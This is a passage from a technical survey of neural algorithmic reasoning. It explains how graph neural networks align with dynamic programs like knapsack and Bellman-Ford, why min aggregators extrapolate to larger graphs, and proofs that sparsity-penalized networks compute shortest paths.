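Min-plus arithmetic gives the correct new distance, 3. Ordinary arithmetic gives a weighted sum of the neighbours' values, which is the basic operation of a graph network. A full graph network pulls back all the inputs of its message function and also applies an MLP to every message. The template doesn't include this MLP, where much of the learning happens.

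### Knapsack as a shortest-path problem

Many dynamic programs can be written as shortest-path problems on a graph of subproblems. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* gives the construction for the 0-1 knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable selection of items whose total weight stays within a capacity. Node $(i, j)$ means that the first $i$ items have been considered and the selected ones weigh $j$ in total. Leaving out the next item leads to $(i+1, j)$ along an edge of length 0. Taking it leads to $(i+1, j+s)$, where $s$ is the item's weight, along an edge whose length is the negative of the item's value. The shortest path therefore corresponds to the most valuable selection.

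One example has a capacity of 4 and three items: A (weight 1, value 2), B (weight 2, value 4) and C (weight 3, value 5). The table shows the shortest distance to each node.

| Items considered | Weight 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| A | 0 | −2 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| A, B | 0 | −2 | −4 | −6 | ∞ |
| A, B, C | 0 | −2 | −4 | −6 | −7 |

The −7 in the last row comes from the −2 in the row above, which represents A alone at weight 1. Adding C brings the weight to 4 and the value to 7. For weight 3, the algorithm keeps −6 (A with B) over −5 (C alone). The smallest number in the last row is −7, so the best selection is A and C.

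A graph network that adds weights and takes minima can execute this program exactly, with one round per item. But it has to run on the 20-node grid, not on a graph with one node for each of the three items. Subset sum, on which Xu and colleagues' graph networks did poorly, would be a path problem on a similar grid. The drawback is that the knapsack grid grows with the capacity as well as with the number of items.

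### Subproblems that are pairs of positions

Matrix-chain multiplication is the problem of choosing the order in which to multiply a sequence of matrices. The order doesn't affect the result, but it does affect how many scalar multiplications are needed. Multiplying a $p \times q$ matrix by a $q \times r$ matrix takes $pqr$ of them. If three matrices have sizes 10 × 2, 2 × 10 and 10 × 3, starting with the first two takes 200 + 300 = 500 multiplications, while starting with the last two takes 60 + 60 = 120.

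Let $m(i,j)$ be the lowest cost of multiplying matrices $i$ to $j$, where matrix $i$ has size $p_{i-1} \times p_i$. The dynamic program tries every place $k$ for the last split:

$$m(i,j) = \min_{i \le k < j}\big[m(i,k) + m(k+1,j) + p_{i-1}\,p_k\,p_j\big].$$

Each subproblem is a pair of positions. A chain of 64 matrices has 2,080 such pairs, counting those that cover a single matrix. A network with one vector per matrix has no natural place to store an answer for each pair. Each vector could in principle hold a row of the table, but the rows get longer as the chain grows, and the vectors have a fixed size.

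Longest common subsequence, which finds the longest sequence of letters that appears in the same order in two words, also needs an answer for every pair of positions, one in each word. Optimal search trees, which place frequently requested keys near the top, need one for every stretch of neighbouring keys. For the common subsequence, making each pair a node is enough, because each candidate extends a single earlier answer and the result is a path through a grid. Matrix chains and search trees are harder because each candidate adds two earlier answers, one for each side of the split, while an ordinary message uses information from only one sender.

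Letting every element communicate with every other does not solve this. *FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) points out that a network can have global communication and still leave the relations between elements implicit in the elements' own vectors. This also applies to transformers, which keep one vector per token.

### Networks with a vector for each pair

Some graph networks already stored a vector for each edge, and on a complete graph every pair has an edge. In these networks, each message went both to the receiving node and into the edge's own vector. Dudzik and Veličković noticed that this breaks the template, which gives each message exactly one destination. An edge also never collected information through other nodes. In the Floyd-Warshall algorithm, which finds the shortest distance between every two nodes, the update for a pair $(i,j)$ compares its current distance with a route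 through an intermediate node $k$:

$$d(i,j) \leftarrow \min\big(d(i,j),\; d(i,k) + d(k,j)\big).$$

They therefore added a message for every triple of nodes. The message for $(i,k,j)$ can depend on the vectors of all three nodes and the edges between them, and the aggregator merges the messages over all $k$ to update the pair $(i,j)$. This design also fits matrix chains, where $k$ is the split point. It is computationally demanding, because 64 nodes have 4,096 ordered pairs but 262,144 triples.

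Dudzik and Veličković tested the design on tasks from CLRS-30, a benchmark of 30 textbook algorithms in which test inputs are larger than training inputs. In the larger of their two experiments, they added triple messages to an existing network and averaged the results over eight training runs on each of 27 algorithms. On the algorithms that require predictions about edges, average test accuracy rose from 35.0% to 39.1%. On the others it rose from 35.4% to 36.3%. Results varied widely between algorithms:

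| Algorithm | Without triple messages | With triple messages |
|---|---|---|
| Longest common subsequence | 52.9% | 67.2% |
| Floyd-Warshall | 8.0% | 17.3% |
| Insertion sort | 12.1% | 19.0% |
| Matrix-chain order | 70.9% | 74.6% |
| Bellman-Ford | 80.1% | 77.7% |

The slight loss on Bellman-Ford fits the theory, since its subproblems are single nodes and triple messages offer no benefit there. Optimal search trees were tested only in the smaller experiment, where the gains were within the variation between runs. The network with triple messages also has more parameters and does far more computation, which could account for part of its advantage. But extra capacity alone would not obviously favour edge-based algorithms, whose average gain was about four times that of the others.

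Later networks also used triple messages. Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner*, included them in a single network trained on many algorithms, and Jung and Ahn (2023), in *Triplet Edge Attention for Algorithmic Reasoning*, built an attention mechanism on them. FloydNet stores a vector for every ordered pair. To update the pair $(i,k)$, it builds a candidate from $(i,j)$ and $(j,k)$ for every intermediate node $j$, and takes a learned weighted average of the candidates. Yu and colleagues report a mean accuracy of 96.6% on CLRS-30, which shows that pair-based networks can improve on the low scores of 2022. However, FloydNet does not execute Floyd-Warshall, because it learns how to combine two pairs instead of adding and taking a minimum, and considers all intermediate nodes at once rather than one at a time.

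### What the shared form proves

The template establishes that a round of Bellman-Ford and a round of message passing have the same form, in that data flows along the same routes and the operations occur in the same places. This is true even of an untrained graph network with random weights, so it does not establish whether training makes the MLPs compute the right messages. In the smaller experiment by Dudzik and Veličković, the best network with triple messages had the right form for Floyd-Warshall, but its accuracy fell from 90% on inputs of the training size to 9% on larger ones.

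The correspondence also gives no estimate of how many training examples a network needs, because Dudzik and Veličković recast alignment as a match between diagrams. A diagram can show that a network has nowhere to store a subproblem, which the original definition leaves to the analyst to notice, but it can't show how hard a step is to learn. Even for the exact knapsack construction, *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* does not guarantee that gradient descent reaches weights that generalize.

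### Algorithms that update a few nodes at a time

An ordinary graph network updates every node in every round, but many algorithms change only a few nodes per round. In the third Bellman-Ford round on the four-node graph, only c gets a new distance, and the network has to reproduce the values of s, a and b unchanged. Dudzik, von Glehn and colleagues (2023) argue in *Asynchronous Algorithmic Alignment with Cocycles* that learning to copy a value exactly is a non-trivial task, which a network faces for most nodes in most rounds of such algorithms.

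One approach keeps the synchronous network, which runs fast on current hardware, but restricts its parts so that the result would be the same if messages arrived and nodes updated at different times. The weakest restriction is that the aggregator ignores the order of messages, as in any standard graph network. The next is that a node can update after every single message and that repeated messages don't change the result. A maximum meets this requirement because $\max(x,x) = x$, but a sum counts a repeated message twice. The strictest restriction is that sending a message early, and again after the sender's value improves, must give the same result as waiting for the final value. Bellman-Ford meets all these conditions, the strictest one because of the distributive law of min-plus arithmetic. It can therefore run in any order, provided every node eventually sends its final distance.

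Addition with carrying shows what changes when a node also has to pass something on. Suppose a node stores the digit 6 and receives 7 and then 8. The first addition gives 13, so it keeps 3 and carries 1. The second gives 11, so it keeps 1 and carries 1. If both numbers arrive together, 6 + 15 = 21, so it keeps 1 and carries 2. The final digit and the total carry are the same either way. Dudzik and colleagues call this requirement, as it applies to what the node passes on, the cocycle condition. They treat anything with a lasting state as a node, a convention that the survey *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning* (2024) also describes. On this view, the pairs in a matrix chain are nodes.

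On CLRS-30, the overall ranking of three networks matched the three levels. On Bellman-Ford, Floyd-Warshall and breadth-first search, where many nodes can update at once, the two stricter networks did much better on larger inputs than the least strict one. On several algorithms that proceed one node at a time, the strictest network gave more consistent results or higher accuracy than the middle one. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the least strict network summed its messages while the other two took a maximum, and that difference alone can have a large effect on larger graphs.

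Some inputs have an order that matters, such as a list to be sorted. An order-independent aggregator discards the order unless the node features contain it. Xu and Veličković (2024), in *Recurrent Aggregators in Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, replaced the aggregator with a recurrent network, which reads the messages one after another. Their model scored 87% on Quickselect, which finds an element of a given rank in an unsorted list. Dudzik and Veličković's networks had scored below 3%, though in a different set-up. However, relabeling the nodes can now change the model's answer.

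### Recursion and the call stack

Depth-first search follows one path through a graph as far as it can, then backtracks to the last node with an unexplored neighbour. The textbook version is recursive. It calls itself on each new node and uses a call stack to store where to resume. The stack can have as many entries as the graph has nodes, so a single fixed-size vector cannot hold it.

*Recursive Algorithmic Reasoning* (Jürß, Jayalath and Veličković, 2023) adds a stack to a graph network. At each step, the network predicts whether to push its current state, pop the top one or do nothing, and it receives the top of the stack as an extra input. In the best version, every node has its own stack. The paper also changes the training hints to record only the current node's predecessor. The original hints recorded every node's predecessor, which is enough to backtrack without memory. The network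 also records its results as it runs, whereas the original had to produce them all at the end.

Training used graphs of up to 32 nodes. On graphs with 96 nodes, the network of Ibarz and colleagues reached 54% accuracy, and the network with a stack at every node reached 100%. Much of the improvement came from changes other than the stacks. With the new hints and step-by-step output but no stack, a network that carried its state from one round to the next reached 79%, and adding node stacks raised this to 99.8%.

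The result supports the idea that memory should match the algorithm, but Jürß and colleagues supplied the correct push and pop operations as training targets. They note that such targets are usually unavailable outside algorithmic tasks. The experiment therefore shows that a graph network can learn to operate a stack when trained on the correct operations, but not whether it would discover recursion by itself.

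### Priority queues

Programs for Dijkstra's algorithm usually store nodes in a priority queue, a data structure that here returns the node with the smallest provisional distance first. Jain, Veličković and Liò (2023), in *Neural Priority Queues for Graph Neural Networks (GNNs)*, built a version that gradient descent can train. The queue holds vectors, each with a strength between 0 and 1. Every node uses attention to select what to remove, which can be a fraction of an item, and receives it as an additional message. In each round, the graph as a whole adds one new vector to the queue. Training requires no labels for these operations.

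After training on 16-node graphs, the best version with a learned queue scored 85% on Dijkstra's algorithm with 256 nodes, against 69% for the same network without a queue. Jain and colleagues also tested a network that received the true queue operations as input, and it scored 76%. When they compared the networks at the end of training instead of at their best validation score, the learned and true queues were nearly equal, at 86% and 85%, and the network without a queue reached 77%. If the benefit came from imitating Dijkstra's queue, the true operations should have helped at least as much as the learned ones in both comparisons, so the extra memory may be useful for some other reason.

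Results on the rest of CLRS-30 are also hard to attribute to the queue. At least one of four queue designs beat the plain network on 26 of the 30 algorithms, including many that use no priority queue. But if all five networks were equally good and differed only by chance, the best of the four would still beat the plain network on about 24. One design taken alone beat the plain network on 17. On four algorithms, that design removed at least half of the remaining error or improved performance by at least half. External memory evidently helps on some tasks, but these scores don't establish that the network used it as a priority queue.

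## Why the aggregation function decides whether a network works on larger graphs

The sample complexity theorem does not cover graphs that are larger or have heavier edges than the training graphs. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a later paper by the group that proposed the thesis, studies what a network computes on inputs that its training distribution could never produce. It finds that MLPs extrapolate linearly on such inputs and concludes that another part of the network has to supply the algorithm's nonlinear steps, which for shortest paths is the role of the aggregator.

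### Straight lines outside the training data

The MLPs in this work use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative numbers with zero. Along any straight line away from the origin, each unit eventually stays active or stays inactive, and from then on the network's output is linear. This simple argument leaves open how far out that happens. Xu and colleagues proved that a trained network $f$ straightens quickly. For any direction $v$,

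$$\frac{f\big((t+h)v\big)-f(tv)}{h}\;\to\;\beta_v \quad \text{as } t\to\infty,$$

where the slope $\beta_v$ depends on the direction and the training data, and the remaining difference shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. The proof assumes an infinitely wide two-layer MLP that learns by infinitesimal steps of gradient descent. Ordinary networks behaved the same way. Xu and colleagues trained MLPs of various sizes on several nonlinear functions and fitted straight lines to their predictions just outside the training region. More than 96% of the fits had an $R^2$ above 0.99, where 1 means perfectly straight.

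Suppose an MLP learns $x^2$ from examples between −1 and 1. At $x=1$ the curve has height 1 and slope 2, so continuing the tangent gives $1+2(x-1)$. This is 3 at $x=2$, where the true value is 4, and 19 at $x=10$, where the true value is 100. A real network's slope would differ slightly from 2 because its last straight piece only approximates the curve.

More training examples from the same range improve the fit within that range. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted $x^2$ with ReLU networks of fixed width, and the error inside the training range fell from 0.399 with 5 examples to 0.052 with 150. The extra examples mainly helped the networks place their bends better within the range, but they give no information about where to bend outside it.

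Linear functions are the exception. Xu and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, the same idealized MLP learns a linear function everywhere if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. When they held one input coordinate constant or allowed only positive values for some coordinates, errors were much larger.

These results depend on the type of network. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that a single layer normalization, a common operation that rescales a layer's values to a standard mean and spread, keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network bounded however far the input moves. In their experiments, plain ReLU networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while normalized ones soon levelled off, even when the target was linear. A module that levels off cannot keep adding edge weights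 to distances as they grow. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) likewise reports that predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs move away from the training data.

### One node with three neighbours

In a shortest-path network with a min aggregator, each node computes

$$h_u = \min_{v \in N(u)} \text{MLP}\big(h_u, h_v, w(v,u)\big).$$

This becomes the relaxation step if the MLP computes $h_v + w(v,u)$, or "distance plus weight", which is a linear function. As an example, take a node with three neighbours:

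| Neighbour | Distance from source | Edge weight | Length of route |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| b | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| c | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The min aggregator returns the correct distance, 6. A sum aggregator with the same messages returns 21. The message function takes one neighbour at a time, so its output can't depend on whether another neighbour offers a shorter route. It has to encode each route length $x$ so that the next module can recover the smallest one from the total. An exponential and a logarithm can do this, as in Deep Sets. If each message is $e^{-3x}$ and the next module computes $-\tfrac{1}{3}\ln$ of the total, the result for 8, 6 and 7 is 5.98. A network that sums its messages can therefore do well on graphs like those in training.

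Now suppose all route lengths are so far beyond the training range that the message function has become a straight line, $a+bx$. The total of three messages is then $3a + b(x_1+x_2+x_3)$, which depends only on the sum of the lengths. Routes of length 12, 14 and 16 therefore produce the same total as three routes of length 14. The correct answers are 12 and 14 respectively, and no later module can recover the difference.

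Additional neighbours can make the exponential method inaccurate even when every route length appeared in training. If the routes through 30 neighbours all have length 6, the method returns $6 - \tfrac{1}{3}\ln 30 \approx 4.87$ instead of the minimum, 6, even though both of its functions are exact.

The sum aggregator fails because the network processes each neighbour separately and then adds the results. Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to the nonlinearity of the minimum, but nonlinearity alone does not explain it. A single ReLU can compute $\min(x,y) = x - \text{ReLU}(x-y)$, and *Tropical Circuits with Scalar Multiplication Gates* (2026) notes that ReLU networks can exactly simulate any algorithm that uses only additions and maxima (or minima), including Bellman-Ford. Multiplying $x$ and $y$ by any positive number multiplies their minimum by the same number, so the function is linear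 along every ray from the origin, and the theorem does not prevent an MLP from extrapolating it.

### Linear algorithmic alignment

Xu and colleagues generalize the shortest-path case using the idea of linear algorithmic alignment. A network has this alignment with a target function if replacing each of its MLP modules with a suitable linear function makes the network compute the target. They hypothesize that such a network can learn the target to any desired accuracy from some training set that covers only part of the input space, though not necessarily from every such set. *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* later gave a proof for min aggregation.

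This is a stricter condition than the original one, which allows any step that takes few examples to learn. The sum of squared differences, used earlier to illustrate savings in sample complexity, meets the original condition because the message function $(x-y)^2$ is easy to learn. But that function is not linear, so the network should fail on numbers further apart than any in training.

A designer can also put the nonlinear step into the input. Xu and colleagues trained graph networks to predict the velocities of stars under gravity. For each pair of stars, they gave the network one star's mass times the displacement between the two, divided by the cube of their distance. This quantity contains no new information, but it leaves only linear functions to learn, and it reduced the errors on unseen masses and distances.

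### The theorem for maximum degree

Xu and colleagues proved their hypothesis for one simple task, finding the largest degree (number of neighbours) of any node in a graph. In the network's single round, each node sums the messages from its neighbours, which amounts to counting them, and a readout then takes the maximum over all nodes. A network whose readout also sums does not extrapolate well.

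The theorem assumes that all nodes have the same features, and uses the same idealized training as before. For each training graph, let $D$ and $d$ be the largest and smallest degrees, and let $N_D$ and $N_d$ be the numbers of nodes that have them. The network learns the maximum degree for all graphs if the vectors

$$(D,\; d,\; D N_D,\; d N_d)$$

of the training graphs span four dimensions, which means that four of them are linearly independent.

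| Training graph | $D$ | $d$ | $D N_D$ | $d N_d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star with 3 leaves | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Star with 4 leaves | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Path of 4 nodes | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Two joined hubs, each with 2 leaves | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Cycle of 20 nodes | 2 | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| Complete graph of 20 nodes | 19 | 19 | 380 | 380 |

The first four vectors are independent, so in theory these four small trees would be enough to train on. No collection of cycles is enough, because the first two entries of a cycle's vector are always equal, and so are the last two.

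Xu and colleagues trained networks on 5,000 graphs of 20 to 30 nodes and tested them on graphs of 50 to 100 nodes. Training on trees or varied random graphs worked well, while training on cycles, ladders or graphs in which every node has degree 4 led to larger errors. Complete graphs also worked well, and Xu and colleagues list them among the successes that the theorem predicts. But the vectors of complete graphs have the same repeated entries as those of cycles, so complete graphs don't meet the theorem's condition, which is sufficient but evidently not necessary.

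### Shortest paths on larger graphs

For shortest paths, Xu and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 graphs with 20 to 40 nodes and edge weights from 1 to 5. The test graphs had 50 to 70 nodes and, in one version, weights of up to 10. Networks with a min aggregator extrapolated well, but networks with a sum aggregator did not. The choice of aggregator mattered much less on graphs like those in training, which supports the distinction between the two kinds of alignment.

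The density of the training graphs also mattered. Errors were high after training on very sparse or very dense graphs and lowest in between. Xu and colleagues suspect that networks learn degenerate solutions at the extremes. A path graph, for example, has only one route between any two nodes, so the network never has to compare routes.

In all these problems, the source and target were at most three edges apart, and every network ran for three rounds. The tests therefore used more nodes and larger weights, but not longer computations.

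Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019) had already tested longer computations in *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*. They used hints for every round to train networks on Bellman-Ford together with breadth-first search, which starts at a source and marks the neighbours of marked nodes in each round until it has found every reachable node. Training graphs had 20 nodes and came from seven families, including grids, trees and random graphs. For Bellman-Ford, the main measure was how often the network identified a node's predecessor, the node just before it on the shortest path. The best aggregator was a maximum, which works as well as a minimum here because $\min(x,y) = -\max(-x,-y)$ and a linear module can reverse the signs.

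| Aggregator | Predecessors, 20 nodes | 50 nodes | 100 nodes | Mean squared error of distances, 100 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 97.1% | 94.7% | 90.9% | 0.24 |
| Mean | 93.8% | 58.6% | 44.2% | 91.6 |
| Sum | 82.5% | 54.8% | 38.0% | infinite |
| Attention over neighbours | 64.8% | 52.2% | 47.2% | 183.6 |
| Attention over all nodes | 67.3% | 50.5% | 43.1% | 58.1 |

The clearest comparison is with the mean, which nearly matched the maximum on graphs of the training size but fell far behind on larger ones. Attention did poorly at every size, although Veličković and colleagues tried two ways to concentrate its weights on a few neighbours.

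On breadth-first search, the network that aggregated messages with the maximum identified reachable nodes in 100-node graphs with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 94.7% for the sum, 92.3% for attention over neighbours and 27.2% for the mean. Veličković and colleagues note that all these networks can learn breadth-first search when trained on it alone. When trained on both breadth-first search and shortest paths, the mean network used most of its capacity for shortest paths, and the sum network's messages became enormous on larger graphs.

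Even with the right aggregator, the network did not learn an exact algorithm. With max aggregation, predecessor accuracy fell to 77.5% at 1,000 nodes and 74.9% at 1,500. After training on 100-node graphs, it reached 96.5% at 1,000 nodes. Accuracy also depended on the kind of graph used in training. On 100-node trees, a network trained only on random graphs scored 70.2%, while one trained only on trees scored 98.4%. The right aggregator also does not ensure that a network learns the intended rule. *MINAR* (2026) examined a min-aggregating network trained on the same two tasks and found that it derived reachability from the shortest-path distance.

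### Attention with a built-in maximum

Attention's weighted average always includes every item, so adding more items dilutes the weight on the highest-scoring one. If one item scores 3 points above all the others, it receives 74% of the weight among 8 items but only 2% among 1,024.

Hashemi, Teska and colleagues (2025), in *Tropical Attention*, replaced the average with a maximum. "Tropical" is the mathematical term for min-plus arithmetic and for its counterpart with maxima, max-plus arithmetic. The new output for token $i$ is

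$$\max_j\,(S_{ij} + v_j),$$

where $v_j$ is the value from token $j$ and $S_{ij}$ measures how well the two tokens match.

Hashemi and colleagues proved that such a network can reproduce $T$ rounds of the max-plus version of Bellman-Ford on an acyclic graph with $N$ nodes, using $T$ layers with $N$ attention heads each. The theorem provides a separate network for each weighted graph, so it does not show that one trained network would work on all of them. The experiments used much smaller networks, with one layer and two heads.

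They still did better than standard attention on most of the eleven tasks. After training on lists of 8 numbers, the tropical network scored 68% at selecting the element of a given rank from lists of 64, against 3% for standard attention. On subset sum, it scored 80% against 18%. On the Floyd-Warshall task, with training graphs of 8 nodes and test graphs of 16, its mean squared error was 20.08, against 37.57 for standard attention. The tropical network's distances were still typically off by about 4.5 on graphs with edge weights from 1 to 15, so it had not learned to compute them exactly.

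On edge weights larger than those in training, the tropical network's error was 59.41, about the same as the 58.17 of a version of standard attention that adapts the sharpness of its attention weights. This is surprising, since a network that adds and takes maxima should handle larger numbers. The reason may be that the network takes the logarithm of its inputs before the tropical operations and applies the exponential afterwards. Adding logarithms multiplies the original numbers, so the network would first have to learn a nonlinear transformation to add a distance and an edge weight.

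### Reachability and the sum

*The Structure Gap* (Patel and Soltanalian, 2026) compared a dense network, a graph network and exact breadth-first search on the simpler problem of deciding whether a path connects two given nodes in a graph. All training graphs had 8 nodes, and half of the test cases had a path.

| Method | 8 nodes | 24 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 97.79% | 73.05% |
| Graph network, four rounds | 99.97% | 95.48% |
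| Breadth-first search | 100% | 100% |

The graph network used a sum aggregator and did far better than the dense network with less than a quarter of the parameters. This is consistent with the argument about shortest paths, because breadth-first search only has to check whether at least one neighbour is marked. If marked nodes send 1 and the others send 0, the next module has to turn any total of 1 or more into 1. This function is flat for totals above 1, and a ReLU network can extrapolate a flat line correctly.

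The dense network was at a particular disadvantage because its input had room for 24 nodes, but the entries for nodes 9 to 24 were always empty during training. The target was always the last node, so in a 24-node test the network had never been trained on an edge at the target's position. Patel and Soltanalian also point out that their larger graphs have more edges per node. The experiment shows that message passing helps with new graph sizes, but it does not compare aggregators.

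### How much of the algorithm the designer supplies

One objection to these results is that choosing the aggregator gives the network most of the algorithm. For example, a min-aggregating network might store one number per node and send the message $a\,d + b\,w + c$, where $d$ is a distance and $w$ is an edge weight. The designer has already supplied the graph, the repeated updates and the minimum, so training only has to find $a = b = 1$ and $c = 0$.

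Xu and colleagues acknowledge that encoding the right nonlinearity often requires expert knowledge or an extensive search over models. Rocha and colleagues go further, arguing that every known remedy for failures outside the training range works because a person built in the right structure. Their argument is largely correct for Bellman-Ford, and it undermines any claim that these networks discovered the algorithm. But anyone can still predict before training which networks will extrapolate.

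No single aggregator suits every task, so designers have to choose. The maximum suits many graph algorithms, but it cannot count, because repeated messages leave it unchanged. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) therefore ranks the sum above the mean and the maximum for telling neighbourhoods apart, which is almost the reverse of their order in the Bellman-Ford experiments. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) tried both the sum and the maximum because all nodes and edges look identical at the start of some tasks.

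Another approach is to supply several aggregators and have the network learn how to use them. *Principal Neighbourhood Aggregation for Graph Nets* (2020) combines the mean, maximum, minimum and standard deviation. However, the training data may not show which of them will extrapolate. In the experiments by Veličković and colleagues, the maximum led the mean by 3 percentage points at 20 nodes and by 47 at 100, a difference that results on the small graphs alone gave little reason to expect.

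*Learnable Commutative Monoids for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) proposes learning the aggregator. This is more promising than using a sum to approximate a minimum, because a learned operation can merge two messages at a time, and a ReLU network can represent the minimum of two numbers exactly. Training would still have to find that operation, and small errors could accumulate as the network applies it to more neighbours.

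## Proofs that a trained graph network computes Bellman-Ford on any graph

Even with the right aggregator, the shortest-path network of Veličković and colleagues became less accurate as graphs grew. But in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, Nerem, Chen and colleagues proved that a min-aggregating network computes nearly correct distances on graphs of every size if its loss on a small set of chosen graphs is close enough to the minimum. Unlike the sample complexity theorem, this result makes no assumption about the distribution of test graphs, so it holds in the worst case.

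The graphs must meet two mild conditions. Their edge weights cannot be negative and must add up to less than a fixed number β. The network receives β instead of infinity as the starting distance of every node except the source.

### Eight small graphs fix five parameters

The simplest case is a network that runs for one round and stores one number per node:

$$h_v = \sigma\Big(r\,\min_{u}\,\sigma\big(p\,d_u + q\,w(u,v) + b_1\big) + b_2\Big).$$

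Here $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero, $d_u$ is the current distance of node $u$, and the minimum is taken over $v$ and its neighbours. The five parameters are the weights $p$, $q$ and $r$ and the biases $b_1$ and $b_2$. The network performs the relaxation step if $rp = rq = 1$ and both biases are zero. Many settings meet these conditions, such as $p = q = 2$ with $r = \tfrac12$, so the theorem concerns the function the network computes, not one particular set of weights.

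The training set contains eight paths. In the two-edge paths, Bellman-Ford has already run for one round, so the middle node starts with its correct distance.

| Graphs | Edge weights | Starting distances | Correct distance of last node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four paths with one edge | $a$ = 2, 4, 6 or 8 | 0, β | $a$ |
| Four paths with two edges | $a$ = 10, 12, 14 or 16, then 0 | 0, $a$, β | $a$ |

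Suppose the network is right on all eight. In a one-edge path, the last node compares the source's message, which depends on $a$, with its own message, which depends on β. If its own message is the smaller one, the output is the same whatever $a$ is. The four correct answers differ, so this can happen in at most one of the four graphs. For the same reason, the inner $\sigma$ can set the source's message to zero in at most one of the others. On the two or more graphs that remain, the output is

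$$rq\,a + (r b_1 + b_2).$$

Two points determine a line, which here must have slope 1 and intercept 0, so $rq = 1$ and $rb_1 + b_2 = 0$. The same argument applied to the two-edge paths gives $rp = 1$, because their second edge has weight 0 and only the middle node's distance matters. A negative $r$ is impossible, because the aggregator would then always select the message that depends on β. The source must also keep its distance of 0, so the network performs the relaxation step on every graph.

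The theorem also allows for small errors. If every output on the eight graphs is within $\epsilon/20$ of the correct value, then on any graph a node at distance $d$ gets a value between $(1-\epsilon)d - \epsilon$ and $(1+\epsilon)d + \epsilon$. For example, if training errors are below 0.005, $\epsilon$ is 0.1, and a node at distance 50 gets a value between 44.9 and 55.1.

### Why a near-minimal loss forces the algorithm

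The main theorem covers much larger networks. They have $L$ layers, each with a message MLP and an update MLP. Every MLP has $m$ layers and can be of any width. The target is the result of $K$ rounds of Bellman-Ford, where $K$ is at most $L$. Such a network has far more parameters than it needs, so fitting a few graphs would not be enough to determine what it computes. Nerem and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the loss:

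$$\text{loss} = \text{mean absolute error} + \eta \times \text{number of non-zero parameters}.$$

Let $M$ be the number of nodes in the training set that the source can reach within the available rounds or has already reached, and let $S = mL + mK + K$. If the loss is within $\epsilon$ of its global minimum, where $\epsilon < \eta < 1/(2MS)$, then on every graph each output is within a factor of $1 \pm M\epsilon$ of the correct $K$-round distance. The proof in the appendix gives the slightly weaker factor $1 \pm 2M\epsilon$, and the abstract of the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory version gives an error of order $\epsilon$.

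The number $S$ is the smallest number of non-zero parameters with which the network can compute Bellman-Ford. For two rounds, two layers and one-layer MLPs, $S = 2 + 2 + 2 = 6$. In each layer, the message MLP needs one weight for the neighbour's distance and one for the edge, and the update MLP needs one weight to pass on the result. With two-layer MLPs, each MLP needs one more weight, so $S$ is 10. One network in the experiments had roughly 1,400 parameters, of which a perfect solution needs only six to be non-zero.

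Two of the training graphs show that fewer non-zero weights are not enough. One is a single edge of weight 1, whose endpoints should finish with distances 0 and 1. If the output of any layer's update MLP did not depend on its input, both nodes would have the same vector after that layer. The graph is symmetric, so no later layer could give them different vectors. Each update MLP therefore needs at least one non-zero weight in each of its $m$ layers, so the update MLPs need at least $mL$ in total.

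The other graph has two parallel rows of $K+1$ nodes. Edges along a row have weight 0, and edges that cross to the next position in the other row have weight 1. The source is at one end of a row, so the far end of that row is at distance 0 and the far end of the other row is at distance 1. To distinguish these two ends, the network needs $K$ layers whose messages depend on both the neighbour's vector and the edge weight, because each such layer carries the difference only one position further. Each of these message MLPs needs two non-zero weights in its first layer and one in each later layer, which adds $mK + K$.

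A network with fewer than $S$ non-zero parameters gives the same output to two nodes whose correct distances differ by 1. Its mean error is then at least $1/M$, which is more than the penalty for all $S$ parameters. A network with more than $S$ has a loss at least $\eta$ above the minimum, and $\eta$ is larger than $\epsilon$. Any network within $\epsilon$ of the minimum must therefore have exactly $S$ non-zero parameters, arranged as above, and no biases. However wide it is, its computation reduces to one number per node:

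$$h_v^{(k)} = \mu_k \min_u\big(h_u^{(k-1)} + \nu_k\, w(u,v)\big).$$

This is Bellman-Ford apart from the factors $\mu_k$ and $\nu_k$. The rest of the training set, on the order of $K^2$ paths with different edge weights, fixes the combinations of factors that affect the output. For $K = 2$, the network multiplies the starting distance by $\mu_1\mu_2$, the first edge weight by $\mu_1\mu_2\nu_1$ and the second by $\mu_2\nu_2$, so all three products must be close to 1. The individual factors can still vary. With $\mu_1 = 3$, $\mu_2 = \tfrac13$, $\nu_1 = 1$ and $\nu_2 = 3$, the network still runs Bellman-Ford, but it stores three times the correct distance after the first round and divides by three in the second.

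### Training with a sparsity penalty

Gradient descent cannot minimize a count of non-zero parameters, because a small change to a non-zero weight usually leaves the count unchanged. In their experiments, Nerem and colleagues replaced the count with the sum of the parameters' absolute values (an L1 penalty) and used squared error instead of absolute error. They trained a two-layer network on two rounds of Bellman-Ford and added eight more paths to the training set to help training converge. The 200 test graphs included short cycles, random graphs and complete graphs with up to 200 nodes. The average relative error was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it.

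On sparse random graphs, they also ran each trained network three times in a row, which corresponds to six rounds of Bellman-Ford.

| Rounds and penalty | 100 nodes | 500 nodes | 1,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rounds, no penalty | 0.0202 | 0.0242 | 0.0183 |
| Two rounds, L1 penalty | 0.0036 | 0.0036 | 0.0035 |
| Six rounds, no penalty | 0.0617 | 0.0881 | 0.0951 |
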